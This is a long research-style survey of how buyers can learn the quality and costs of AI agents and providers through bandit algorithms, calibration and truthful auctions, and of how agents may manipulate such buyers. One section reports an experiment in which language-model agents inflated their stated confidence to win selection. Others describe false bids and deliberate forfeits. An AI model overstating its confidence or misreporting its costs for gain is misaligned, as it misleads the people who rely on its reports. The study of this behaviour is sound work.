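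Predictions also need initial data. Liu and colleagues suggest grouping agents by their published benchmark results, with an optional warm-up in which each agent handles a few trial conversations. After that, the published algorithm matches requests to agents using its current predictions, with no bonus for uncertainty, so an agent that does poorly by chance in its first few conversations could go unused, as under a greedy policy. Capacity limits make this less likely, because when the preferred agents are full, some requests go to others.

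### Correcting what agents say about themselves

Another option is to ask agents how confident they are and correct their estimates. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that divides a question into steps and auctions each step. Every model gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can do the step. A calibrator uses the records of similar tasks to convert this to an estimated success rate, and the step goes to the model with the best combination of estimated success and cost. Because the models receive no payments, the calibrator has to correct unintentional overconfidence but not strategic misreporting.

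The correction can be large. For xAI's grok-4-1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 22 percentage points to 2. The effect on accuracy, in percent, was:

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction with stated confidence | Auction with calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
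| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

On four of the five benchmarks, an auction that used the models' self-assessments without adjustment did worse than using a single model for everything. The auction too often picked the model with the most inflated self-assessment.

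Only part of the gain in the last column comes from calibration. On MMLU-Pro, dividing questions into steps raised the single model's accuracy to 70.0% with no auction. Updating the calibrator during the test with the correct answers, which a buyer usually doesn't have, accounted for another 1.2 points of the gain. Without these updates, accuracy was 70.7%.

The calibrator needs graded answers too. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on more than a dozen public datasets, and they call a universal calibrator "data-hungry". It helped least on SciCode, which tests scientific code, whereas they had trained it on competitive programming. A narrow calibrator needs much less data. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, 200 graded examples raised a standard accuracy score from 51.4 to 54.3. But a simple router that copies the best choice from the most similar past question scored 54.1.

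### Who should pay for the learning

The main objection to all these methods is that they move exploration elsewhere instead of removing it. EA-RAM trained its predictors on graded answers to 70% of the questions in each dataset. IEMAS needs a warm-up, and Agora needs calibration data. Providers may have to do similar work to learn their own quality. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) argue that language models are bad at predicting their own chances of success and token costs. Their agents therefore have to learn what each task is worth to them by reinforcement learning over many auctions.

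Defenders can reply that learning a provider's quality may take fewer trials if the provider does it instead of each buyer. If 50 buyers each give a provider 100 trial jobs, the provider does 5,000 jobs to establish much the same facts, while 100 tests of its own might serve all the buyers. The saving is smaller when buyers have different tasks or judges, because under EA-RAM a provider has to predict each buyer's judge as well as its own performance.

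Providers may also have better reasons to explore than buyers do. Suppose a newcomer has a cost of 50 cents, and its success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 90%. A correct answer is worth a dollar, the judge is perfect, and the best rival's score is 30 cents. The newcomer's expected score is 25 cents, so an honest bid never wins. But it could bid high enough to win the first 100 jobs, at an expected loss of five cents each, or $5 in total. If its success rate turns out to be 90%, it makes ten cents on each of the next 9,900 jobs, or $990. The newcomer therefore has good reason to pay for its own trial, and the buyer still gets an average of 30 cents per job throughout. Bidding above its current estimate isn't truthful in the sense of EA-RAM's theorem, which covers a single auction, but here it leads to a better choice of provider.

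This works only if the winner can expect enough profit to pay for the learning. Gemp and colleagues point out that if every agent has an exact copy, competition reduces profits to zero, so nobody has a reason to take part. In their experiments, agents that were similar but not identical did make profits. In EA-RAM's simulated market, the winner's margin was 0.44 on a cost of 13.80, which would pay for very little testing. Close competition made false bids less profitable under AUCB, but here it also leaves providers with less money to find out how good they are.

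A noisy evaluator makes outcome-based payment more expensive, especially if the buyer can't fine providers for failure. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) proposed paying providers according to an automated evaluator, such as a pass/fail test for code. Suppose a good model costs the provider ten cents more per answer than a poor one. If the evaluator passes 95% of the good model's answers and 55% of the poor one's, the buyer has to pay 25 cents per pass to make the good model worthwhile for the provider, or about 24 cents per answer on average. With a noisier evaluator that passes 85% and 65%, the buyer has to pay 50 cents per pass, or about 43 cents per answer.

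Saig and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a cheap check, such as the length of the answer, and paying for a careful evaluation only when the first result justifies it. The careful evaluation can still use up the whole benefit. In one of their examples, a good answer is worth 2 and costs the provider 1, but the buyer must spend another 1 to tell it from a bad one. In theory, the buyer could inspect very rarely and promise an enormous reward when it did, like the lottery in the resampling mechanism. Saig and colleagues rule this out as unrealistic, for example by not letting the buyer pay more after an inspection than without one.

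Even an accurate judge may become less reliable once payments depend on it. Chen, Xin and colleagues warn that providers may learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user. The acceptance rate then rises while the true success rate doesn't, and the buyer pays for more accepted answers that don't succeed. To detect this, the buyer has to check a sample of answers by some better method, so it still has to pay for some learning of its own.

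## Whether agents manipulate a buyer that learns

Buyers would use a long trial or a payment lottery because they predict that agents would otherwise exploit their learning. If that prediction is wrong, the added expense is unnecessary.

Agents can exploit a buyer's learning in two ways. They can name a false price, as A does in the two-round example, or they can change the results that the buyer sees. A labelling firm can rush its work to save money, or persuade someone in the buyer's office to pass wrong labels as correct. The theory of manipulated results mostly leaves out prices, so it covers only part of the risk for a buyer who uses a mechanism like AUCB.

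### Agents that keep part of what they produce

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer who hires one agent per round. The agent's work turns out to be worth between zero and one dollar. The agent sees this amount, passes on as much as it likes and keeps the rest, much as a contractor does by cutting corners. The buyer sees only what it receives.

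In the paper's example, one agent's work is always worth a dollar and the other's 80 cents. The buyer uses EXP3, a bandit algorithm that has low regret even if an opponent chooses the results. If the agents compete, the first gives the buyer slightly more than 80 cents of value per job, gets nearly all the jobs and keeps about 20 cents per round. The second earns nothing. If both agents keep all the value, the buyer gets nothing but still hires each about half the time. The first agent then averages 50 cents per round and the second 40, so both earn more than they would by competing.

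Such an arrangement has to withstand each agent's temptation to pass on one cent and take all the work. Suppose both agents' work is worth a dollar, and each can see what the other passes on. Each passes on nothing until the other passes on something, and from then on it passes on the full dollar. After a defection, the buyer could get the full dollar from the other agent, so whatever the defector keeps adds to the buyer's regret. A learning rule that keeps the buyer's regret low therefore sustains the arrangement, because it leaves a defector almost nothing to gain.

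Braverman and colleagues prove that agents can do nearly as well when they see only who gets each job. An agent that has fallen behind and is less likely to get the next job gives the buyer a tiny amount, which draws the buyer back towards an even split. If the split becomes too uneven, the agent with fewer jobs starts giving the buyer everything it earns. With two agents and a buyer whose regret bound is about √T, the buyer's total income is only of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms.

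The result applies only to very long runs. The proof allows the agents' job counts to differ by up to 6√(Tδ), where T is the number of rounds and δ is the bound on the buyer's regret, which must be at least √(T log T). Over 10,000 rounds, the permitted difference is more than 10,000 jobs, so the punishment could never start. The version for more agents allows at most T^(1/3)/log T of them, which is seven for a million rounds. Allowing 100 agents would take more than ten billion rounds.

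The agents also need to know the buyer's algorithm well enough to predict who is likely to get the next job. The theorem shows only that there is a stable arrangement that is bad for the buyer. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether the same buyer could do well under a different stable arrangement.

### Paying agents to reveal what they can do

Their remedy is a second-price auction for quality:

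1. The buyer hires each agent once and asks it to pass on an amount equal to its average value.
2. It chooses the agent that passed on the most and tells it the second-highest amount.
3. It hires this agent in nearly all the remaining rounds, on condition that it passes on exactly the second-highest amount each time. If the agent ever fails to, the buyer stops hiring it.
4. At the end, it gives the agents a few extra jobs on which they can keep everything. The number of extra jobs grows with the logarithm of the amount each agent passed on in step 1.

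The extra jobs make it best for an agent to pass on its true average value in step 1. An agent with an average value of μ that passes w to the buyer gives up w once and gains about μ · log w from the extra jobs. Its net gain, μ · log w − w, is largest when w equals μ. In the example, the buyer receives 80 cents in all but seven or eight rounds. Braverman and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee more than the second-best average in the worst case.

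This works only if agents know their own averages and those averages don't change, because it relies on learning the agents have already done. Agents must also be able to go into debt. An agent that delivers a dollar 90% of the time and nothing otherwise would still have to pass on, say, 60 cents after a failure.

Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, study agents that can't pass on more than they have just produced. For example, a shop that owes commission on its sales can hide a sale but can't invent one. They report that under this limit the earlier remedy adds regret of order T^(2/3) for the buyer.

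The mechanism hires the agents in turn and drops each one when its record is clearly worse than the best. A dropped agent later receives a bonus of about 16 log T divided by the gap between its average and the best average. The last remaining agent must keep its average at or above the runner-up's, allowing for chance, and at the end the buyer refunds whatever the agent passed on above that level.

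Suppose the agents average 90 and 60 cents per job over 10,000 rounds. If the weaker agent is honest, the buyer drops it after about 820 jobs and pays it a bonus of about $491. If the weaker agent hides ten cents per job, it looks 40 cents worse than the better agent, so the buyer drops it after about 460 jobs. It saves $46, but its bonus falls to $368. Early removal limits how much an agent can gain by hiding results, so the bonus can be smaller than after a fixed trial, in which an agent could hide everything until the end.

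Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that honesty is each agent's best strategy whatever the other agents do. The buyer's regret, measured against receiving the second-best average in every round, is of order √(nT log T) in the worst case. This doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) lower bound, because that bound applies to auctions, where agents report private values or costs instead of results.

In the example, the bonus takes about 8% of the $6,000 that the buyer would receive at 60 cents per round. Over a million rounds, it would take about 0.1%. With 100 firms and 10,000 single hires, each firm would do only 100 jobs, and after those the buyer still couldn't drop even a firm that seemed 80 cents worse than the best.

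### Agents with a limited budget for deception

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. In its model, each agent wants as many jobs as possible and can make its results look better, but only within a fixed budget. A restaurant on a review site, for example, can afford to give away only so many free dishes.

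Suppose the best labelling firm is right 90% of the time, and a rival that is right 60% of the time can pass off 30 wrong labels as correct. After 100 jobs, about 90 of the rival's labels appear correct, so it looks as good as the best firm. After 1,000 jobs, the same 30 labels raise its average by only three percentage points. If the deception wins the rival about 100 jobs, the buyer gets about 30 fewer correct labels than the best firm would have supplied, which equals the number the rival faked.

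Feng and colleagues prove that this holds in general, up to constant factors. Under UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy (which usually hires the current favourite but sometimes picks at random), regret is at most of order

max(B, n log T),

where B is the agents' total budget for deception and the gaps in quality are fixed. The bound covers any pattern of manipulation, including one that responds to results along the way. Under UCB, an agent does best to spend its whole budget at the first opportunity, whatever the others do. The buyer then does lose an amount proportional to the budgets, so the bound can't be much lower.

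The simulations used three agents with average results of 5, 8 and 10. Each ran for 10,000 rounds and was repeated 100 times. Regret rose roughly linearly with the total budget, and Thompson sampling had the lowest regret of the three methods.

The guarantee holds only if nobody can spoil the best agent's results. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker who can alter anyone's results can make UCB's regret proportional to T by changing them by a total of only about log T. A buyer should therefore worry more about firms sabotaging a rival's work than about firms exaggerating their own.

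### Manipulation when the buyer hires a set

Dong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations*, extend this model to sets. Their algorithm, SCUCB, scores each agent by

average + √(3 ln t / 2m) + B_max / m,

where m is the number of jobs the agent has done and B_max is the largest budget any agent has. This is CUCB with an extra bonus, which keeps the buyer exploring until every record is long enough to dilute the deception. For n agents and fixed gaps, the regret is of order n log T + n · B_max.

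The buyer pays for this extra exploration even if nobody cheats. If B_max is 30, the extra bonus is 0.30 after 100 jobs and 0.03 after 1,000 jobs, the number each labelling firm would do over the whole run if the work were split equally. The buyer also has to know B_max. Feng and colleagues' buyer runs ordinary UCB on the results it sees, and they write the manipulation as a separate term only for the analysis. Dong and colleagues misread this algorithm as needing to know how much each agent has spent so far, so they present needing B_max instead as an improvement.

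Dong and colleagues also prove that, for single hires under a version of UCB, an inferior agent that wants many more than log T jobs needs a budget that grows at least in proportion to that number of jobs. They say the result extends to sets of agents if the members collude. They conjecture that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than B_max.

In simulations with ten agents, two hires per round and 5,000 rounds, SCUCB had 8% to 25% less regret than CUCB. The gains were much smaller on labels that 284 real workers gave to Amazon reviews. With two hires per round and a B_max of 500, regret on one set of labels was 27,377 for SCUCB and 27,787 for CUCB, a difference of 1.5%. Thompson sampling did far worse, at 39,607, although it had done best in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

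Dong and colleagues used real workers but simulated manipulation by giving each worker a random probability of answering honestly. A dishonest answer would usually make a worker look worse, whereas the theory concerns workers who look better than they are. The test therefore provides little evidence about how real workers behave or how well SCUCB protects a buyer from them.

### Whether manipulation costs the agent money or saves it

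The two lines of theory disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what agents gain. In Feng and colleagues' model, deception uses up a budget, so it has to stop. A firm that bribes a checker fits this model. In Braverman and colleagues' model, the agent profits from every job on which it holds something back, so it can continue indefinitely, as a firm that rushes its labels can. Asking too high a price is also closer to this second model because it uses up no budget, so the strong firm that asked for 50 cents instead of 30 could do so for all 10,000 rounds.

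The models also differ in what an honest agent earns. Braverman and colleagues' agents earn nothing if they pass everything on to the buyer, so they have little reason to try to keep being chosen. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, by Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, instead assumes that every job is worth one unit to the agent, minus the effort it puts in. The agent can save effort by performing below its natural level, or work harder to perform above it, up to its own maximum.

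A class of bandit algorithms, including UCB and ε-greedy, provably has an equilibrium in which the most capable agents perform as well as they can. When the top performance level is public knowledge and at least two agents can reach it, the buyer's average result approaches that level. When the level isn't known, the buyer also runs a form of second-price auction.

The buyer should also be safe if agents are careless or irrational. Whatever the other agents do, the buyer gets at least the best honest agent's average, minus a loss that becomes negligible over time. If the best agents can reach 1.0 and the best honest agent averages 0.7, the buyer approaches 1.0 in equilibrium and gets about 0.7 at worst.

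Esmaeili and colleagues avoid the collusion problem by assuming that agents see only their own jobs and results, and don't know which round it is. They consider this realistic for platforms such as Uber and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their result suggests that a buyer can discourage poor work by paying agents enough above cost to make future jobs valuable, and by hiding who else gets work. But agents in their model don't set prices, so the result doesn't show that the same measures would make agents bid honestly.

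When tasks vary, agents may also lie about what they are offering. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) considers sellers who exaggerate the features of their products to get more recommendations. The platform uses other sellers' results to predict how a product with the claimed features should perform. It removes a seller if even a cautious prediction is higher than a generous estimate of that seller's actual results. This needs no payments, but it works only if other sellers offer similar products. A seller with a unique product can escape detection, and the bound on regret can then grow in proportion to T.

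### Language models exaggerate when it wins them a place

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether language models would overstate their confidence to get selected. For each of 200 web-search queries, six agents built on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro models competed for two places. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model to state its confidence again under different payoffs. This gave 1,200 reports per condition:

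| Payoff | Average change in confidence, compared with neutral | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0 | 0% |
| Reward for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Reward for selection and for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy reward was a Brier score, which falls by the square of the error. An agent that exaggerated by 0.2 could therefore expect to lose 0.04, while a place was worth 1. A purely selfish agent would have exaggerated whenever doing so was enough to win a place, but only about half of the agents below the cutoff did so.

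Poor arithmetic may explain some of this restraint. In another test, the models had a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the tool may not account for the whole increase.

The models also responded to incentives to be honest. Zhou and colleagues propose audited pivot scoring, which deducts the value of being selected, charges an agent for displacing a rival, and rewards accuracy on a random sample of answers. Under this mechanism, with the same tool, only 0.8% of agents crossed the cutoff. The mechanism requires an accurate figure for the value of being selected. In a simulation with computed best responses, a 5% error in that figure reduced the share of queries with the intended ranking from 100% to 46.5%.

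This is direct evidence that language-model agents will make false claims when doing so wins them work, but it doesn't show how they would treat a buyer that learns. The payoffs covered a single round, so no agent had to give up a job now to get better ones later. A learning buyer could also discount an agent's claims after comparing them with its results, much as Agora's calibrator does.

### How well language models set prices

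To profit from a false bid, an agent has to be good at pricing. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with a benchmark called Bazaar, in which a language model competes with three simple programs to sell to 24 customers for about 79 rounds. The model chooses one of 125 versions of a product for each customer, sets a price, and learns which offer won. Partway through, half of the customers change their preferences without warning.

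Ahmed and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them in ten runs per setting. These are some of the results:

| Merchant | Profit | Sales won | Profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra-high effort | $2,976 | 67.8% | $2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 77.9% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76.0% | $1.38 |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | 66.4% | $1.17 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning effort | $266 | 36.2% | $0.40 |

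The best model earned only 32% of the profit possible with hindsight. Thompson sampling, which used only wins and losses, beat six of the 11 models at their basic settings. GPT-5.4 at high effort won most of its sales but missed out on $5,058 by charging too little, more than twice the profit it made.

These results suggest that the tested models would often miss a profitable false bid that depended on small differences in price. They are weaker evidence about cases like the strong firm's, where a wide range of high bids is profitable. More reasoning also raised GPT-5.4's profit sevenfold, and stronger models have appeared since, so a buyer shouldn't rely on its agents being bad at pricing.

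The customers in Bazaar don't learn, but the rival programs do, in a simple way. After winning a customer, a rival raises its price to that customer by about a dollar on average. After losing, it lowers the price by about 50 cents, but never to less than a dollar above cost. Suppose a rival is already at its lowest price and no other rival's price is close. If the model deliberately loses one sale, it can charge about a dollar more in the next round and 50 cents more in the round after. This is profitable if the lost sale would have earned less than about $1.50.

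This is the same kind of move as A's in the two-round example, but we can't tell from profits and win rates whether any model made it on purpose. Ahmed and colleagues found that models did give up some sales deliberately. Of the bids in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered the most basic product at cost, 59% were explicit forfeits. But a model may forfeit a sale simply because it has given up on that customer.

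### What would count as direct evidence

Observations from real platforms show that participants distort results, but not why. Feng and colleagues mention field experiments in which users rewarded for trying new options gave higher ratings. Dong and colleagues say that misleading presentation to attract clicks is common on recommendation sites, and Esmaeili and colleagues cite evidence of poor work in online labour markets. A worker may submit a poor label to save time, without considering how it affects later hiring. Neither these observations nor the two tests with language models measure whether agents manipulate the learning itself, by giving up or underpricing work now to change whom the buyer hires later. Simulations such as Chen and colleagues' search over false bids show that damaging bids exist, but not that agents would find them.

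An experiment could separate the possible motives by giving each agent a known cost, so that a false bid is easy to see, and assigning agents at random to three buyers:

- The first buyer learns from every round and pays that round's critical price.
- The second follows the same rule but replaces its agents after each round, so they have no future jobs to plan for.
- The third runs a fixed trial, freezes its estimates, and then holds an auction.

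The first two buyers' agents would name a new price every round. If both groups overcharged equally, the likely cause would be confusion about the auction or poor arithmetic. If the first buyer's agents overcharged more, they would probably be planning ahead. Comparing these results with the third buyer's would show how much of the problem a truthful mechanism removes in practice. The experimenter could also fix the result of every possible job in advance, then replay each run with one agent bidding honestly to measure what that agent had gained by lying.

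An experiment would have to vary the amount of competition, because a strong firm with one much weaker rival can gain far more by lying than one of 100 similar firms can. Finding no manipulation in a crowded market would be weak evidence that there is none in a market with a few very different firms. Agents would also need several complete runs to learn which lies increase their profit, because a person or a language model that bids honestly in its first run may lie in its tenth.

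## How large the exploration bill is when the agents are language models

Preventing manipulation makes sense only if it costs the buyer less than the manipulation would. Most of the cost of prevention comes from exploration, and depends on how many trial jobs the buyer needs, what each one costs, and how soon the results go out of date.

Suppose the labelling company wants to know the quality of each of its 100 firms to within five percentage points, and wants to be 99% sure that all 100 estimates are that accurate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a firm's average is off by more than 0.05 after m jobs is at most 2e^(−0.005m). With 100 firms, this has to be no more than 0.01/100, so

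m ≥ ln(20,000) / 0.005 ≈ 1,980 jobs per firm,

or about 198,000 hires. The company planned only 100,000 hires in all, ten in each of 10,000 rounds. Hiring ten firms at a time cuts the trial to about 19,800 rounds, but the company still pays for 198,000 jobs.

Few buyers need to know that much about every agent. Explore-then-commit accepts larger errors in return for a shorter trial. With n agents, g contexts and one hire per round, Chen and colleagues set the trial at (ng)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) rounds, so it takes up a share (ng/T)^(1/3) of the run. Ignoring constants, the shares are:

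| Agents and contexts | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds | Rounds needed for a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 1 context | 7.4% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 32,000 |
| 10 agents, 10 contexts | 21.5% | 10.0% | 4.6% | 800,000 |
| 100 agents, 10 contexts | 46.4% | 21.5% | 10.0% | 8,000,000 |

Halving the share of rounds spent on exploration takes eight times as many total rounds, and getting it below 5% takes more than 8,000 · ng rounds. Even the trial that uses 21.5% of 100,000 rounds yields only about 22 results for each agent in each context, so a typical estimate could still be off by about ten percentage points.

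Frozen-payment UCB would explore for only 10,000 of those 100,000 rounds, which may be too few. Chen and colleagues note that getting enough results for every combination typically takes around ng · log(Tng) rounds, or 18,400 here.

### What a trial job costs

The same number of hires can be trivial or ruinous. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, tests a system that chooses among three language models, the most expensive of which costs about 530 times as much per request as the cheapest. At those prices, 198,000 trial jobs would cost:

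| Job | Price per job | 198,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000029 | $6 |
| Request to Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | $105 |
| Request to Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | $2,970 |
| Label from a firm, at the cost cap | $1 | $198,000 |
| Long software task, at an assumed $20 | $20 | $3,960,000 |

Exploration adds little to the costs of a company that sends millions of short questions to small models, but a company that hires agents for long software tasks may never have enough work to justify a trial of 100 agents.

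Truthful exploration raises the bill. If the buyer pays every explored agent the same cap, the cap has to cover the most expensive agent. With a cap of 1.5 cents, 1,980 trials of Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $30 instead of 6 cents. The buyer could instead base a separate cap for each model on its public price, but a provider with few other customers would then have a reason to raise that price before the trial.

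Grading the answers can cost more than buying them. If checking each answer takes 25 cents' worth of a person's time, 198,000 checks cost $49,500, whichever model wrote the answers.

### An auction in which providers learn their own costs

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) designs a platform for a user with a long stream of similar questions. The user sets a minimum quality, such as 76% correct answers, and wants the cheapest provider that reaches it. The platform learns the providers' quality while the providers learn their own average cost per answer, which they don't know at the start because it depends on how much text their models write for this kind of question.

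Every provider names a price before each query. The platform then follows these rules:

1. It sends one query to each of the N providers in turn and pays the cap, c_max, for each answer.
2. From then on, it adds a UCB bonus, β(m), to the average score of a provider that has answered m queries. Providers whose total reaches the minimum quality form the "optimistic qualified set".
3. If any provider in this set has answered fewer than k · (t/N)^α queries by query t, the platform picks one such provider at random and pays it the cap. These are forced trials. The platform chooses k and α, a number between 0 and 1.
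4. Otherwise, the query goes to the provider in the set with the lowest value of bid − c_max · β(m).
5. That provider receives its critical price, which is c_max · β(m) for its own m, plus the lowest value of bid − c_max · β(m) among the others in the set. The payment can't exceed the cap.

With high probability, the bonus in step 2 keeps every provider that meets the minimum in the set, while a provider that falls short drops out once its record is long enough. A provider whose quality is ε below the minimum gets at most about (4/ε²) · ln(57N/(δε⁴)) queries after the first, where δ is the chance of error that the platform accepts.

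### Why providers would bid their costs

Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that it is a "robust equilibrium" for every provider to bid its average cost so far. This bid gives a provider the best possible worst-case result, over everything it doesn't know about its rivals and the number of queries left. In the worst case, the current query is the last one, so the provider gains nothing from planning ahead, and the second-price rule makes an honest bid best.

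This is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness over the whole run, because a provider that expects more queries may not care about that worst case. Rontogiannis and colleagues give an example in which two providers have costs of 10 and 20 cents and the cap is one dollar. If the cheaper provider bids honestly, it wins the third query at 20 cents and loses the fourth. If it asks for 30 cents in both rounds, the rival wins the third query and loses part of its bonus. The cheaper provider then wins the fourth query at about 51 cents, so its profit rises from 10 cents to 41. Firm A did the same thing in the earlier two-round example.

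With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the total gain from such tactics is at most of order T^α + T^(1−α/2), so the average gain per query shrinks towards zero as T grows. With α = 3/4, the value used in the experiments, this bound grows like T^(3/4), as it does for frozen-payment UCB.

If providers do bid their costs, the share of queries that go to the cheapest qualified provider approaches 100%, and the average payment approaches the average cost of the second-cheapest. The payment bound shrinks fastest when α is 2/3. The number of forced trials is then at most about k · N^(1/3) · T^(2/3), the same order as the trial phase of explore-then-commit with one context. But the platform spreads these trials over the whole run and stops giving them to providers it has ruled out.

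### What the tests with Llama and Qwen models found

Rontogiannis and colleagues simulated providers with recorded answers from small models in the Llama and Qwen families. One test used 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and the other used 546 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Each ran for 70,000 queries, with many passes through the same questions, and they repeated it 30 times. They had no data on true costs, so they took list prices from the model-hosting site Hugging Face and assumed that these were 25% above cost. The money figures here are in dollars per million queries:

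| | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Providers (of which qualified) | 9 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Minimum share of correct answers | 76.4% | 14.5% |
| Cheapest qualified provider | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Its average cost | 16.1 | 43.0 |
| Its list price | 20.1 | 53.8 |
| Cost of the next qualified provider | 34.4 | 50.7 |
| Average payment, whole run | 28.2 | 47.0 |
| Average payment, last pass | 30.3 | 48.3 |
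| Average payment, last pass without forced trials | 27.5 | 47.4 |

On GPQA, where the two qualified providers had similar costs, the user ended up paying 10% less than the list price of the cheaper one. On GSM8K, the nearest qualified competitor cost more than twice as much as the winner, and the user ended up paying 51% more than the winner's list price. If the GSM8K run had continued, the price would have risen further towards 34.4.

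All 70,000 queries cost only about $2 on GSM8K and $3.30 on GPQA. Forced trials made up 5% of the GSM8K queries but about 18% of the spending, because the cap was more than six times the winner's cost. In the first pass, they made up 24% of the queries and two thirds of the spending.

Much of that money went to providers the user didn't want. Qwen2-0.5B, which got only 35% of the mathematics problems right, answered an average of 36 queries in the first pass. It made about six times as much profit per query as Qwen2.5-3B, the provider the platform was looking for. No provider lost money over the first pass in any run, so even a very weak provider would have had good reason to join.

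The best provider became the most frequently chosen only after about 10,000 queries on GSM8K and 30,000 on GPQA. During the first pass on GSM8K, unqualified providers received 69% of the queries, and only 69% of the answers were correct. A buyer that always used the model with the lowest price per token would have got 84% right from the start and paid only the list price. That was partly luck, because the best provider happened to have the lowest price. On GPQA, the same rule picked only unqualified models.

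A fairer baseline screens providers for quality in the same way, then chooses the one with the lowest list price and pays that price. On GPQA, this baseline paid 51.2 over the whole run, and the auction paid about 8% less. Both sent the same share of queries to unqualified providers.

The proven bounds are much more pessimistic than the results. They don't guarantee that the best provider leads until after about 64,000 queries on GSM8K and 154,000 on GPQA. The bound on payments, by its formula, applies only after about 1.3 million queries on GSM8K and 3.9 million on GPQA.

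Learning can be far slower when the gap between a provider's quality and the minimum is small. On GPQA, Llama-3.2-1B was 3.7 percentage points below the minimum, and the platform needed about 11,000 queries to rule it out. In another GPQA test, with nine providers and a lower minimum, one provider was 2.8 points short. The platform never ruled out that provider, which answered about 11,000 of the 70,000 queries.

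That test also shows how forced trials affect incentives. The best provider's cost was 13.0 and the next qualified provider's was 23.6, but the average payment outside forced trials was only 13.2 at the end of the run. The unqualified provider was cheap, and its bonus kept the price down. The best provider therefore made almost no profit by bidding honestly, like the strong firm in the earlier UCB example.

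In the four-provider test, forced trials largely removed this problem. By the end, Llama-3.1-8B had answered about 57,500 queries and its qualified rival about 3,000, all but the first of them forced. Their bonuses were worth 1.2 and 4.5, so the price was 1.2 + 50.7 − 4.5 = 47.4, which left Llama a profit of 4.4 per million queries. Without forced trials, the rival would have kept a larger bonus and the price would have been closer to Llama's cost, so part of the exploration bill pays for honest bidding as well as information.

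The simulated providers all bid their estimated costs, so the main tests don't show how real providers would behave. In a separate test on GPQA, the best provider bid about 4.8 (11%) above its cost, while the others bid 4.8 below theirs. The best provider's share of the queries fell from 82% to 10%.

### Why the bill comes back

Providers release new models, change their prices and sometimes alter a model without telling anyone, so a buyer has to keep paying for exploration and can't spread a one-time cost over many years. Taberner-Miller designed ParetoBandit for these conditions. It hires one model per request at a posted price, which avoids the problem of false bids.

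ParetoBandit reduces the weight of earlier results by 0.3% with each new request, so a result keeps 37% of its original weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. This limits how precise the buyer's estimates can become. Even if the buyer sent every request to one model and ignored differences between requests, its estimate would be only about as precise as a plain average of 670 results. The accuracy in the opening calculation required 1,980 results, so the buyer could never reach it with this weighting.

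To test whether ParetoBandit would detect an unannounced drop in quality, Taberner-Miller lowered Mistral-Large's average score from 0.92 to 0.75 for 608 requests and kept its price the same. With a moderate budget, ParetoBandit reduced Mistral-Large's share of the requests from 71% to 50%, so half the requests still went to a model that now scored below Llama-3.1-8B and cost 18 times as much. After Mistral-Large's score recovered, its share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests.

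Forgetting also makes exploration more expensive. As old evidence fades, the bonus for uncertainty grows, which can make expensive models look worth trying again. A version of ParetoBandit that forgot old results but had no budget control spent up to 5.5 times its limit. With budget control, ParetoBandit never exceeded its limit by more than about 4%.

New models were cheap to add. ParetoBandit sent each new model 20 requests regardless of its score, then let it compete with the others. When Taberner-Miller added a good, cheap model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the system adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 trials. It rejected a bad model every time. Exploration used about 1% of the requests that came after a new model was added. Even at Gemini-2.5-Pro's price, 20 requests would cost only 30 cents.

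That figure is encouraging, but 20 results are too few to distinguish two models that are five percentage points apart. The test also replayed a fixed table of scores, so the same answer always got the same grade. Live feedback would be noisier and often arrive late.

Newcomers are more expensive when they name their own prices. If a fifth provider joined the GPQA auction after 70,000 queries, the published rule for forced trials would send it about 2,600 queries in a row at the cap, unless it did badly enough to drop out first. The platform could use a gentler rule, but a newcomer with a short record would then have a large bonus and could hold down the winner's price.

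Explore-then-commit can't react to an unannounced drop in quality, so a buyer using it would have to schedule new trials in advance. With 100 agents and ten contexts, one trial takes 10% of a million rounds. If the buyer starts afresh every 100,000 rounds, the trials take 21.5% of all rounds.

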